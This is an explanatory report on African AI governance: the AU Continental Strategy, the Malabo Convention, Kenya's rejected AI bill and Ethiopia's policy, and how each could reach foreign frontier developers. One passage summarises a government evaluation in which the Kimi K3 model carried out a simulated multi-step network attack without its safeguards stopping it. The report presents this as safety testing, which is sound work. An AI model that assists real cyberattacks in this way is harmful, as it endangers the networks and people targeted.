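# Sovereignty over AI safety standards in Africa: can and should African states set rules for foreign frontier models?

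## What does sovereignty over AI safety standards mean?

Sovereignty over artificial intelligence (AI) safety standards is a state's power to decide how safe an AI model must be when people use it in that state's territory, and to make companies comply. The issue matters to most of the world because companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable models. It is especially pressing for African governments, which own very little of the technology and only recently began writing rules for it. Mauritius published the continent's first national AI strategy in 2018. In *AI Regulation in Africa* (allAfrica, 2026), Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u count over a dozen African states that have since adopted some form of AI policy, and name Kenya and Ethiopia as countries with draft AI laws.

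"Safety" has no agreed definition here. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, use it broadly to mean preventing and reducing harm from AI systems. This includes everyday failures, such as a model giving false answers in an African language, and severe AI risks, in which the most capable models could cause mass casualties or economic loss on a national scale. Wiaterek et al. expect the damage from advanced AI to fall disproportionately on Africa, and therefore argue that the region needs its own safety experts.

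### Frontier models and their makers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, translating, and answering questions about tax or medicine. A model at the frontier one year has usually fallen behind it by the next.

American companies build the leading frontier models. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many ability tests into one index, found that every model at the top of the index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months in data through December 2025. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra joint first in October 2026, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind.

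Chinese developers lead in open-weight models. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces humanlike text. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, American companies generally keep the weights of their best models on private servers, so customers can use the models but can't get copies of them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone with enough hardware can download them, run the model and alter it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, while the American open-weight model Amazon Ergo was 177 days behind.

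Closed and open-weight models pose different problems for a regulator. The supplier of a closed model can change it or cut off a whole country's access to it, but nobody can recall an open-weight model from the computers that already hold it.

### Four things that people call standards

Broadly, a safety standard is any rule, binding or voluntary, on how safe an AI model must be or how its developer must show that it is safe. People use the word "standard" for four different things, which vary in who writes them and how binding they are.

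One kind of safety standard is a law, which binds the people and companies it covers. A regulator or court can punish a breach. The usual example is the European Union's AI Act. It sorts AI systems into four classes of risk, from minimal to unacceptable, according to *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026).

A technical standard is a detailed specification that the members of a standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), have agreed on. Companies do not have to follow it unless a law or a contract requires them to.

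Safety evaluations test whether a model can or does behave in ways that could cause harm. Some come from AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and advise governments on their risks. In July 2026 two such bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes an exercise in which the model had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The assessment reports these findings but does not order Moonshot to do anything.

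Developers also write their own safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and can change them. Each framework sets out which dangers the company will test for and what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous.

A law can make a technical standard compulsory, the standard can specify how to run an evaluation, and the developer can then run that evaluation under its own framework. A parliament in Accra or Nairobi could therefore pass an AI act while deciding very little of what it requires.

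### Owning the technology, controlling data, deciding the rules

"Sovereignty", like "standard", is hard to pin down. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of the international debate, warns that writers who use the term may have quite different aims. Kugler and Tavengerwei (2024), in *Navigating Digital Sovereignty*, include regulation, infrastructure and technology, and data governance among the dimensions of sovereignty, and the African literature fits these categories fairly well.

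Much of the writing on AI sovereignty in Africa is about owning the technology. The Institute for Security Studies' *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa's artificial intelligence sovereignty* defines AI sovereignty as the ability to develop, host, regulate and use AI systems with meaningful autonomy. AI4D's *AI Sovereignty in Africa* (2025) defines it as the capacity of nations to create, develop and govern AI independently. Both definitions combine regulating AI with building it. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) similarly uses the term to mean Africa's ability to control its own technology infrastructure, and a Brookings essay on Kenya calls for a baseline of domestic ownership. Africa is far from sovereign by this measure, since foreign vendors supply 80 to 90% of its cloud services, according to *The illusion of African AI sovereignty* (Joseph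 and Moloto, 2026).

Other writers use sovereignty to mean control over data. Whitehead (2026) observes in *The new meaning of digital sovereignty in Africa* that African debates have often centred on where companies and governments store data, how it crosses borders and who has authority over it. Behind these debates is a complaint about what a Mail & Guardian article calls a "data drain": outside Africa, companies capture, process and store most of the information that Africans generate, and little of its value comes back. The usual remedy is to keep sensitive records within the country. *Digital Sovereignty in Africa* gives electoral data as a case where this matters.

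The remaining sense is regulatory sovereignty, which for AI means a state's power to decide for itself which rules apply to AI used in its territory, and to enforce them. *Digital Sovereignty in Africa* also describes sovereignty in this sense, as a state's right to develop and use the policy instruments it needs to govern cyber activity within its legal territory. Whether African states can and should set safety rules for foreign frontier models is a question about regulatory sovereignty. Ownership and data matter to this question only where they affect a government's ability to enforce its rules.

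States regulate imported goods and foreign companies all the time, so they do not need to own a technology to regulate it. Some policymakers and experts still link the two, objecting that the African Union is trying to regulate something Africa does not own, according to ISS Africa. Singh and Sengupta (2025) offer a more useful view in *Sovereign AI*, which divides sovereignty into data, computing power, models and norms. They treat it as a continuum, so a country can be weak on computing power and still fairly strong on norms.

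Nigeria's dealings with Twitter show a state exercising power over rules for technology it did not own. Segun and colleagues recount that in 2022 the Nigerian government sought backend access to the American platform so that it could delete posts it considered inappropriate or anti-government. They cite a newspaper report of the government's claim that Twitter had agreed to this and to registering in Nigeria. The government's power came from its authority over business done with Nigerians. The case is limited as evidence because it rests on the government's own account and concerns a social network. Segun and colleagues present it as a warning about how governments can use foreign technology to suppress dissent, and the power to set rules for foreign companies does not guarantee that the rules will protect anyone.

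A harder difficulty is that a state may have authority it cannot use. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) defines domestic sovereignty as the organisation of public authority within a state and that authority's ability to exercise effective control. A statute supplies only the authority. *Who Can Change Course?* similarly argues that the practical reach of jurisdiction over data and platforms depends on technical and organisational capability. That capability is scarce. Segun and colleagues found in 2025 that only 26.8% of the states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

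The rules themselves may also come from abroad. *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* (Jili, 2026) maps Africa's digital economy layer by layer and finds foreign influence in the regulatory layer too. In that layer, the European Union shapes formal legal standards through the Brussels effect, in which EU rules spread abroad because companies apply them beyond the EU or other states copy them. American and Chinese companies govern in practice through the platforms and infrastructure they run. *Decolonizing the governance of artificial intelligence in Africa* (Effoduh, 2026) argues that African AI frameworks copy external models with little adaptation to local legal traditions and ways of knowing, and so reproduce hierarchies from colonial rule. Imported norms, meaning rules or standards written for another jurisdiction and then adopted or applied in Africa, do not by themselves cancel regulatory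 sovereignty. A parliament that copies a foreign rule after weighing the alternatives has still made a decision, though it exercises much less choice if it copies the rule because nobody in the ministry had time to draft another. It may be impossible to tell from the text of the act which happened.

### Where a state can act on a foreign model

A government can try to influence a model at five points between its creation and any harm it may cause. For a foreign frontier model, these points are in different places.

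| Point | What a state might require | Where it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Limits or tests while the developer builds the model | Abroad |
| Release | A safety evaluation before the developer offers the model to anyone | Abroad |
| Entry to the market | Registration, a local representative or proof of testing before the company serves local customers | In the African state, though the company may have no office there |
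| Use in a sector | Conditions on the bank, hospital or ministry that uses the model | In the African state |
| Redress after harm | Compensation, a fine or an order to stop | Harm in the African state; developer and assets usually abroad |

The developer's home government has by far the most control over release. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers because, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a US export control directive required it to suspend access by foreign nationals. Any African customers therefore lost access because of a US government decision, until Anthropic later restored both models.

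Governments can test a foreign model once they have access to it. Britain and the United States published their test results on Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot released the model and four days before the deadline it had set for posting the weights. Testing the model did not give them the power to block it.

An African state can first impose conditions on a foreign model by its own authority when the model enters its market. If the developer has no establishment in the country, the law needs extraterritorial reach, meaning it applies to the company anyway. When many countries set different conditions for the same model, the rules become fragmented. States can reduce this fragmentation through mutual recognition, an agreement by which one country accepts another's approval or test as its own. Market-entry conditions are poorly suited to open-weight models, because a local firm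 can download one without the developer ever doing business in the country.

Rules on use are the easiest to apply, since local inspectors can reach the organisation that uses the model. A central bank, a health ministry or the data protection authority (the national regulator that enforces personal data law) may set them. Local regulators also know things that developers do not. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) points out that a developer does not always know the local regulatory environment, the contractual obligations involved or the commercial damage an action could cause.

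African states have partial control over redress. A court in Lagos or Kigali can hear a claim about harm done there and rule against a local bank or clinic. Collecting damages from a developer in California is harder and may require the help of an American court.

Within its own territory, an African state can therefore intervene only after someone else has built and released the model. This may not matter much for a biased loan decision or bad medical advice, because rules on banks and clinics apply where the harm occurs. It matters a great deal for severe AI risks, because an attacker on another continent could use an open-weight model against an African power grid without entering the African market or belonging to an institution that a local regulator supervises. *Final Authority in AI Governance* grants that anyone worried chiefly about irreversible mistakes has good reason to focus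 on the developer, where a check can work before a dangerous capability spreads.

### The African institutions

National parliaments, regulators and courts hold most of the legal power described above. Several bodies also work across borders.

The African Union (AU), a political organisation of 55 member states, coordinates African positions on AI and adopted the Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy (the Continental Strategy) in July 2024. In *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, Spiniello (2026) asks how the AU can influence global norms while control over infrastructure and agendas remains concentrated elsewhere.

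The regional economic communities are blocs of states that each cover part of Africa, such as the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), the East African Community and the Southern African Development Community (SADC).

Smart Africa is an alliance of governments and outside partners that promotes digital development. It included 40 governments in May 2025. The alliance set up the Africa AI Council, which Wiaterek and colleagues expected to avoid heavy regulation.

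The African Organisation for Standardisation is an intergovernmental body that works to harmonise technical standards among its member countries.

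## What has the African Union agreed on AI safety, and whom does it bind?

The African Union has agreed on an AI strategy that lists safety among its aims. The strategy does not require member states to pass laws, and it places no duties on the companies that build frontier models. The AU's treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, the Malabo Convention, binds the states that have ratified it, but governments agreed on its text in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT was released.

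### The Continental Strategy

The Executive Council of the African Union (AU), where foreign ministers usually represent the member states, adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) at a session in Accra on 18 and 19 July 2024. A committee of African communications ministers had asked for work on a common African stance on AI in 2019. The AU Commission, the union's secretariat, drafted the text with technical support from UNESCO and held online consultations in April 2024.

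Most of the document is about economic development. Its summary lists five focus areas: harnessing AI's benefits, addressing its risks, building capabilities such as computing power and skills, cooperating within Africa and beyond, and attracting investment. A later chapter includes governance and regulation as a sixth. The document sets out 15 areas of action under these focus areas.

| Purpose | Areas of action, with their numbers in the Strategy |
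|---|---|
| Rules | Governance and regulation (1), ethical principles (10), technical standards for safety and security (11) |
| Wider use of AI | Public services (2), priority sectors such as farming and health (3), private companies (4), start-ups (5) |
| Capabilities | Datasets and computing (6), information integrity and media literacy (7), skills (8), research (9) |
| Money | Public and private investment (12) |
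| Cooperation | Among African states (13), in global AI governance (14), partnerships with other regions (15) |

The timetable runs from 2025 to 2030. In the first phase, which covers 2025 and 2026 and is almost over, the AU and its members were to create governance frameworks, write national strategies and raise money. A review follows in 2027, and work on the core projects starts in 2028.

The Strategy also sorts the risks of AI into four categories: environmental risks, system-level risks such as bias and loss of privacy, structural risks such as unemployment, and risks to African values. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, contrast these with the categories in the EU's AI Act. Under the EU's act, a company's legal duties depend on the risk class of its system. The AU's categories describe what AI might damage, so a regulator cannot use them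 to determine what a particular developer must do.

### The safety provisions

The eleventh area of action provides for adopting and implementing "technical standards to ensure the safety and security of AI systems across the Continent". Such a standard could set out, for example, how to test whether a model refuses to help with a cyberattack. The Strategy does not name one or assign the job of writing one. Its chapter on safety and security lists five actions:

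- set up an expert group on AI, peace and security
- raise awareness and build states' capacity on the same subject
- designate a centre of excellence to analyse risks
- upgrade national cybersecurity
- hold an annual conference.

None of the five is a technical standard.

Borrowing from information security, the same chapter defines safe and secure AI systems as ones that unauthorised and malicious people cannot get into, that leak no data, and whose operators find and contain any breach quickly. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute similarly reads the eleventh area as an attempt to keep malign actors such as terrorists from gaining access. This kind of definition misses much of what worries people about frontier models, because a model can help a paying customer plan an attack on a power grid without any breach.

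The African Union also lists wider dangers: cyberattacks, fraud, child abuse images, synthetic media that erode trust in government, and physical risks where AI runs critical infrastructure or weapons. The list comes from a British government paper, so the AU's main account of generative AI's dangers is partly imported. In a separate chapter on global governance, the AU gives its Commission the job of leading Africa's part in debates on "future planetary and existential risks of AI". It treats severe AI risk as a subject for international discussion and attaches no domestic rule to it.

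A "Call for Action" near the front of the document contains three more concrete requests. The first is for member states to develop "innovative and agile regulatory instruments" for the safety and security challenges of advanced AI systems. The other two are for the AU Commission to host an annual conference on AI safety and security in Africa and to establish an expert group on AI's impact on peace and security. Only the first could produce rules for a foreign developer, and it is addressed to 55 separate governments.

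The Strategy's closest proposal to a check on frontier models, in its governance chapter, is a regional AI Ethics Board. The board would review applications from research groups "seeking to develop novel, large-scale AI systems" that could significantly affect African societies. Taken literally, this means an African body would review a model before it is trained. But OpenAI and Moonshot train their models abroad and have no reason to apply, and the Strategy provides no penalty for a group that goes ahead without the board.

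The rest of that chapter advises governments to start with existing laws, including those on consumer protection, competition, cybersecurity and personal data, before looking for gaps. It proposes independent national bodies to oversee AI and give people redress, along with model legislation that states could adapt. It cites the EU's AI Act, a Canadian bill and British regulation as emerging best practice. The Canadian bill lapsed in January 2025 without becoming law.

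### What the AU has done since 2024

The expert group exists, and the AU's Peace and Security Council asked for it before the Strategy did. The Council has 15 elected member states and deals with conflict on the continent. It held its first session on AI on 13 June 2024, five weeks before the ministers met in Accra, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from Amani Africa, a research organisation that follows the Council's work. The Council told the Commission to set up an advisory group, study AI's effects on peace, stability and democracy, and propose options for governing AI on the continent, including its military use.

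The Commission set up the group in March 2025. It has nine members, according to TheCable's *Samson Itodo appointed to AU advisory group on AI*, and is now chaired by Itodo, who runs the civic organisation Yiaga Africa. According to the African Union's *AU Advisory Group on AI*, the group includes regional representatives, AU departments, and partners from the United Nations and think tanks. It has a renewable four-year term and must report every six months. Its tasks include helping bring AI into peacebuilding, elections and early warning of conflict, and advising on misinformation and on ethics in military operations, but they do not include testing models.

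The group's main products were still unfinished in the spring of 2026. It had met in Nairobi in December 2025 to plan a Common African Position, an agreed statement that all AU members can take into international talks. In its *Communiqué* (2026) of 16 April, the African Union Peace and Security Council noted progress on a policy brief and asked the Commission to speed up both the position and the study, which the Council had requested "as soon as possible" almost two years earlier. On 5 November, the Council opened a joint retreat with its EU counterpart in Addis Ababa. AI governance in relation to peace and security was one of the four topics there, along with terrorism and maritime security (allAfrica, 2026).

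It is less clear whether the AU has set up the Strategy's annual safety conference, which was meant to discuss safety themes and build states' capacity to deal with them. In February 2026 the AU Assembly, the meeting of heads of state and government, decided to establish a yearly AI for Africa Conference, following a first one in Cape Town in September 2025. Amani Africa traces the decision to a briefing by South Africa's president on the G20 summit. The Commission and the Ethiopian government also held a high-level dialogue in Addis Ababa in May 2025. According to the AU, its closing statement mentioned infrastructure, datasets, computing and skills, and the reduction of risks to society. Both events have a much broader subject than the conference in the Strategy. In August 2025, Segun and colleagues were still proposing an annual AU forum on AI safety and security as something new.

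Regulatory instruments have advanced least at the continental level. National governments have done more, though unevenly. In March 2025 the Peace and Security Council called for an African Charter on AI to guide responsible use. In April 2026 it called more loosely for the "progressive development" of frameworks or a charter. It also directed the Commission that month to "explore the establishment" of an African centre of excellence on AI. Under the Strategy's timetable, the AU should be designating such centres by the end of 2026, including one for safety and security.

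The April communiqué is more forceful about control over technology than about safety. The African Union Peace and Security Council wants Africa to ensure its sovereignty "in the entire AI ecosystem", and supports industrial policies that promote data localisation, technology transfer and disclosure of source code. Disclosing source code would be a large demand to make of Anthropic or Google, and an inspector with the code alone could not tell whether a model was dangerous. The code that runs a language model is fairly short, and the model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights.

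### How an AU text becomes law

Under the AU's rules of procedure, the Assembly and the Executive Council can issue regulations, which apply in every member state, and directives, which bind states to an objective but let them choose the means. Recommendations, declarations, resolutions and opinions are only guidance. A strategy is also guidance, so governments have no legal duty to act on any of the Continental Strategy's 15 areas of action. Okolo and Raji describe it as non-binding guidance that lays the foundation for a binding regional instrument.

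Decisions of the Peace and Security Council have more legal weight, because the states that joined its founding protocol agreed to accept and carry them out. The Council adopted its April communiqué under that protocol, but the communiqué requires very little of member states. In it, the Council mostly "encourages", "emphasizes" and "requests", and most of its requests go to the AU Commission.

African states usually bind themselves by treaty. The AU Assembly adopts the text, and governments may sign it to show support. Each state then ratifies the treaty through its own constitutional procedure and deposits the ratification with the AU Commission. Once enough states have done this, the treaty enters into force, but only for those states.

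The Malabo Convention shows how long ratification can take. The AU Assembly adopted it on 27 June 2014, but it needed 15 ratifications to enter into force. The fifteenth, from Mauritania, came in the spring of 2023, and the convention took effect on 8 June 2023, almost nine years after its adoption. It then bound 15 states, or 27% of the AU's members. These included Ghana, Rwanda, Senegal and Zambia, but not Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt or South Africa, which are some of the continent's largest markets for AI.

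The convention covers electronic transactions, personal data and cybercrime. It requires each party to have an independent data protection authority and restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect a person. These rules can apply to a bank that uses a foreign model to refuse loans. The convention does not require developers to test models before release. Its duties fall on states, which must pass their own laws before companies have anything to comply with.

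Dersso and Habu (2026), in *From Optimism to AI Realism*, want the Peace and Security Council to explore how the commitments of states that ratified Malabo could strengthen AI governance. This is attractive because the treaty is already in force and nobody has to negotiate another. This approach would work best for harms that involve personal data or hacking. The AU would need new rules for severe AI risk. If a treaty adopted at the end of 2026 moved at Malabo's pace, it would take effect in late 2035, when frontier models will have little in common with those its drafters knew.

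Alongside the Malabo Convention, the African Union has the AU Data Policy Framework of 2022, which it describes as a blueprint for national data governance systems. Like the Strategy, the framework is guidance. A planned regional instrument on data sharing and cross-border transfers for AI is supposed to follow both the framework and the convention. In *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, the Future of Privacy Forum expects data protection and data governance laws to play a key role in how Africa regulates AI. That seems right for the near term, because many countries already have such laws and officials to enforce them.

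Human rights law applies more widely than any of these texts, since every AU member except Morocco has ratified the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. In 2021 the commission that supervises the Charter adopted Resolution 473, which calls on states to ensure that AI is compatible with Charter rights and remains under human control. The resolution is only a recommendation, but the rights it interprets are binding. Someone harmed by a government's use of a foreign model could therefore have a complaint against the government under the Charter, but the developer, as a private company, is not a party to the Charter.

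### The Kigali declaration and the Africa AI Council

Some continental commitments on AI come from outside the AU's lawmaking system. At the Global AI Summit on Africa, held in Kigali in April 2025, around 50 African countries endorsed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. Its best-known promise is a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, which would draw on public, private and philanthropic money. It also includes commitments on skills, data, computing and markets. The declaration includes safety as a general aim but sets no test for models to pass and provides no inspector to run one. It is a political statement that needs no ratification, which helps explain how so many governments could endorse it within days, while the Malabo Convention took nine years to collect 15 ratifications.

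The Africa AI Council grew out of the same effort. Smart Africa set it up and appointed both ministers and people from outside government. The council can coordinate projects and make recommendations, but it cannot legislate, fine a company or keep a model off the market, because Smart Africa has no such powers to give it. It could still take on safety work. Segun and colleagues mention calls for a regional AI safety taskforce under the council, and themselves propose an African AI Safety Institute and an early warning system that would test models in more than 25 African languages. When they wrote, several African countries had computer security incident response teams, but the continent had no dedicated AI safety institute.

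### The regional economic communities

A group of neighbouring countries might find it easier to agree on binding rules than all 55 AU members. Officials from ECOWAS, the East African Community and SADC contributed to the Continental Strategy, and the AU expects the regional economic communities to hold forums, encourage investment and help governments find gaps in their laws. In 2024 the AU said the communities' own digital strategies dealt with the foundations for AI, such as infrastructure, skills and regulation, which fall short of safety standards for frontier models.

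The communities differ considerably in legal power. ECOWAS has already used its power on a related subject. In 2010 its heads of state adopted a Supplementary Act on personal data protection, which forms part of the ECOWAS treaty and obliges members to legislate. Nigeria, by far the largest member, did not pass its data protection statute until 2023, so even a binding regional text can take more than a decade to produce a national law. The East African Community has a legislative assembly, and its treaty gives Community laws precedence over similar national ones on matters of implementing the treaty, so an East African AI act is legally conceivable. SADC has tended to use model laws, such as its 2013 model law on data protection, which governments can copy, change or ignore.

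Southern Africa also has a text specifically on AI, the Windhoek Statement, though SADC did not issue it. Seven countries agreed on the statement at a forum that UNESCO convened in 2022. It recommends action on data, education and governance across the region and is not binding either.

### Is a shared text worth having if it binds nobody?

Critics see a gap between what the AU writes about AI and what it can carry out. In *Strategic paradox*, Turobov (2025) examined 99 AU policy documents and public statements from 2017 to 2024 and found a confident, future-oriented programme that asserts an African approach to AI "before the material conditions exist to sustain it". The safety provisions fit this description, because they call for technical standards when most African governments employ no one to evaluate advanced models. The Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* argues that implementing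 regional frameworks depends on national commitments and strong state institutions.

A shortage of money and engineers cannot explain every gap, however. The African Union could have defined safety to cover a model's behaviour and named the office responsible for the eleventh area of action without spending anything.

Divided responsibility within the AU adds to the problem. The department for infrastructure and energy produced the Continental Strategy, while the department for political affairs, peace and security leads work on the advisory group. Ethiopia's prime minister became the AU's champion for AI in February 2026, and the Africa AI Council belongs to Smart Africa. Dersso and Habu warn that the many initiatives across the AU could fragment its policy. They call for a single AU-wide governance framework based on African human rights law and the continent's existing texts on data and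 cybersecurity.

Spiniello defends the Strategy on other grounds, reading it, together with the Malabo Convention, the Data Policy Framework and an African declaration on freedom of expression, as a way for states to set out shared priorities and coordinate their positions before international negotiations reach their final stages. Much other writing on digital power treats the United States, China and the EU as the sources of rules and everyone else as recipients. States can coordinate through a text that binds none of them. Most African governments cannot send specialists to every meeting on AI, so an agreed continental position gives their delegates more to work with.

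The AU has adopted a common position before, in January 2024, when its Peace and Security Council set out how international law applies in cyberspace. The document gave African diplomats positions they could use in UN talks on legal questions that states were disputing, such as respect for sovereignty. The Continental Strategy gives delegates much less on AI safety. It does not specify which tests a frontier developer should run, who should see the results, or what should happen when a model fails. Member states could settle these points in the Common African Position, if the advisory group's work on peace, security, democracy and development covers them.

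## Do national AI laws and bills in Africa reach foreign developers?

The definitions in Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill are broad enough to cover a foreign developer, but the bill has no rules specific to frontier models, and a Senate committee has recommended dropping it. Ethiopia has an AI policy and some general statutes on computers and data. Morocco, Nigeria and Egypt have national AI strategies, which create no legal duties for companies. South Africa published a draft policy in April 2026 that proposed an AI regulator and a safety institute. The minister withdrew it 16 days later because its reference list included works that do not exist.

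### Kenya's AI bill

Senator Karen Nyamu's bill appeared on 19 February 2026 and had its first reading on 2 April, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026). On 6 February, the High Court had issued an order on an urgent petition. The petitioners argued that Kenya's lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened rights such as privacy and equality, iAfrica reported. In its AI strategy for 2025 to 2030, the government had also acknowledged that Kenya has no dedicated AI law and said it expected regulation to develop gradually (EY, 2026).

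Under the bill, an AI Commissioner would classify AI systems as unacceptable, high, limited or minimal risk. The EU's AI Act uses a similar scheme, and The Standard's *Karen Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI* lists alignment with that act among the bill's aims.

The bill places its main duties on "providers" and "deployers", and the Kenyan law firm Oraro has published the definitions with comments. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer puts a system into service or uses it for anything beyond personal purposes. If a Nairobi hospital uses an OpenAI model to summarise patient records, the hospital is clearly a deployer. OpenAI looks like a provider, but its duties are much less certain.

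Part of the uncertainty is whether the bill covers companies outside Kenya. Its definition of a provider doesn't depend on where the company is, which would help a regulator. But neither Oraro's text nor the Senate's digest includes a clause on extraterritorial reach or a duty to appoint a local representative. A Kenyan court would have to decide whether a company places its model on the market by letting Kenyans sign up on an American website.

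The Kenyan bill also has no category for general-purpose models, whose developers have separate duties under the EU's act. Its definition of AI includes systems that produce content, so it covers ChatGPT, but its heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems, which are those used in critical sectors, including healthcare, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration. A frontier model belongs to no sector until somebody uses it in one, and the bill does not specify whether OpenAI becomes the provider of a high-risk system when a hospital signs up for ChatGPT.

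The bill is much easier to apply to a local start-up. A Nairobi company is a provider if it downloads an open-weight model, adapts it to give farmers planting advice and sells it under its own name. Its product is probably high-risk because agriculture is on the list.

Providers and deployers of high-risk systems would have to do several things before deployment:

- assess the risks and put safeguards in place, including human oversight
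- assess the effects on human rights
- get consent from anyone whose likeness or voice the system will imitate.

None of this happens before the model's release, which may have taken place abroad months earlier. The bill does not require a safety evaluation of dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack. High-risk systems do not need a licence either. The Commissioner would review the assessments for public-sector systems, but a private hospital could write its own assessment, keep it on file and start using the system.

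Some duties make little sense for a company that rents access to someone else's model. Both providers and deployers of high-risk systems must keep records of "training datasets" for at least five years, but a hospital that uses a closed model has no practical way to get its training data. The drafters seem to have had in mind a company that builds an AI system for one purpose and knows what went into it.

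The bill's most relevant power for severe AI risk is a ban on any system in the unacceptable class, which it describes only as systems that "pose severe threats". The Commissioner could in principle put a frontier model in this class once the minister for information and communications had issued regulations setting out the classes. Anyone in Kenya who then deployed or operated the model would commit an offence, unless the regulations made an exception. The ban would work even if the developer ignored Kenya, because it also applies to local users, but it would not stop an attacker in another country.

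The Commissioner's office could enter premises after reasonable notice, demand records, summon witnesses and order companies to comply. It could also investigate complaints and audit systems already on the market. The power to enter premises is useful against a bank in Mombasa, but less useful against OpenAI, which keeps its records and most of its staff outside Kenya.

The most serious offences, which include deploying a banned system and skipping a required risk assessment, carry a fine of up to five million shillings (about $39,000), up to two years in prison, or both. A fine of that size could close a small start-up but would be negligible for Google. For lesser offences, such as failing to disclose how a system works, the maximum is one million shillings or six months in prison. Company directors are also guilty if they knew about the offence and did not exercise due diligence. The office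 could also impose administrative fines, whose size the bill leaves to later regulations.

Even these penalties are poorly drafted. The bill lists its offences in clause 35, but the penalties apply to offences "under section 34", which covers public bodies' duty to comply with the act. Another clause allows a reserve fund for purposes that the "Data Commissioner" sees fit, though the office belongs to the AI Commissioner. The wrong title looks like a leftover from Kenya's data protection law. Parliament could fix both mistakes with short amendments, but a defence lawyer would use the first to challenge the penalties.

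The bill made little progress after April. Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), an entry in a Kenyan bill tracker, still listed it at second reading on 10 August, with no recorded vote. In October the Senate's committee on information and communication technology rejected it. *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the committee found the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young industry. Oraro had called the same penalties reasonable and proportionate. Ngugi also mentions fines based on a company's annual turnover, which would matter far more to a large foreign developer, but the bill's penalty clause contains only the fixed amounts.

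On 4 December, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* that a Kenyan Senate committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the AI bill. Although the recommendation is not a vote of the full Senate, it makes passage in this form unlikely.

The committee was mainly worried about local developers, and its concern seems justified. Ngugi points out that Kenya's AI industry consists largely of start-ups that adapt open-source tools for farming, health, lending and education. Most of these fields are on the bill's high-risk list. The bill would therefore have given small Kenyan companies much clearer duties than the foreign developers whose models they use. A future bill could address both problems by giving developers of general-purpose models their own duties and basing fines on turnover.

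### Ethiopia's AI policy

Ethiopia's Council of Ministers approved a National AI Policy on 27 June 2024, and it took effect immediately. Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Ethiopia* (2026) describes a risk-based approach with impact assessments for high-risk uses, non-binding guidelines on fairness and human oversight, and later rules for sectors that need stricter controls. Under the policy, the government also promises to support start-ups and aims to make Ethiopia an African centre of excellence in AI development by 2035.

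A policy of this kind directs ministries but does not make an AI company liable for anything. Yilma and Mutung'u count Ethiopia among the countries with a draft AI law, but the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice found in July 2026 that the country still regulated AI in criminal justice only through policy. For healthcare, Hirko found no specific and comprehensive AI legislation in *Policy and Legal Frameworks of AI for Healthcare in Ethiopia*. In September 2026 the Council of Ministers approved a package of measures on government institutions, data governance, electricity, tax and defence, and sent key bills to parliament, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia* (2026).

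Ethiopia does have general statutes that apply to the use of AI. Its 2024 data protection law gives people rights against fully automated decisions. Its 2016 Computer Crime Proclamation criminalises unauthorised access, data interference and attacks on critical infrastructure. It also covers illegal interception, which can bring up to five years in prison and a fine of 10,000 to 50,000 birr, or a few hundred dollars at most. A prosecutor could use this law against someone who used a frontier model to break into an Ethiopian network. It would be much harder to use against the model's developer, who only supplied a general tool.

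The Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute coordinates the policy and develops standards under it. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Ministers Regulation No. 510/2022 establishing Artificial Intelligence Institute* describes it as an autonomous federal body that answers to the prime minister. The institute therefore has the political backing a regulator would need, and it has more engineers than most African ministries. But it also builds AI, and has worked with the Federal Supreme Court on a system that transcribes hearings and answers the public's questions, and with the federal police on a crime-reporting app. If the government also made it the regulator, the institute would be checking its own products, and it might be reluctant to obstruct foreign companies whose models it wanted to use.

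### Morocco, Nigeria and Egypt

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) compares the national AI strategies of Morocco, Nigeria, Egypt and other African countries. It rates Morocco and Nigeria high for attention to safety and Egypt low. Nigeria's strategy includes a formal risk assessment framework with explicit risk categories. According to the paper, Morocco has stressed the risks of advanced AI more than any other African country, in both policy documents and public statements.

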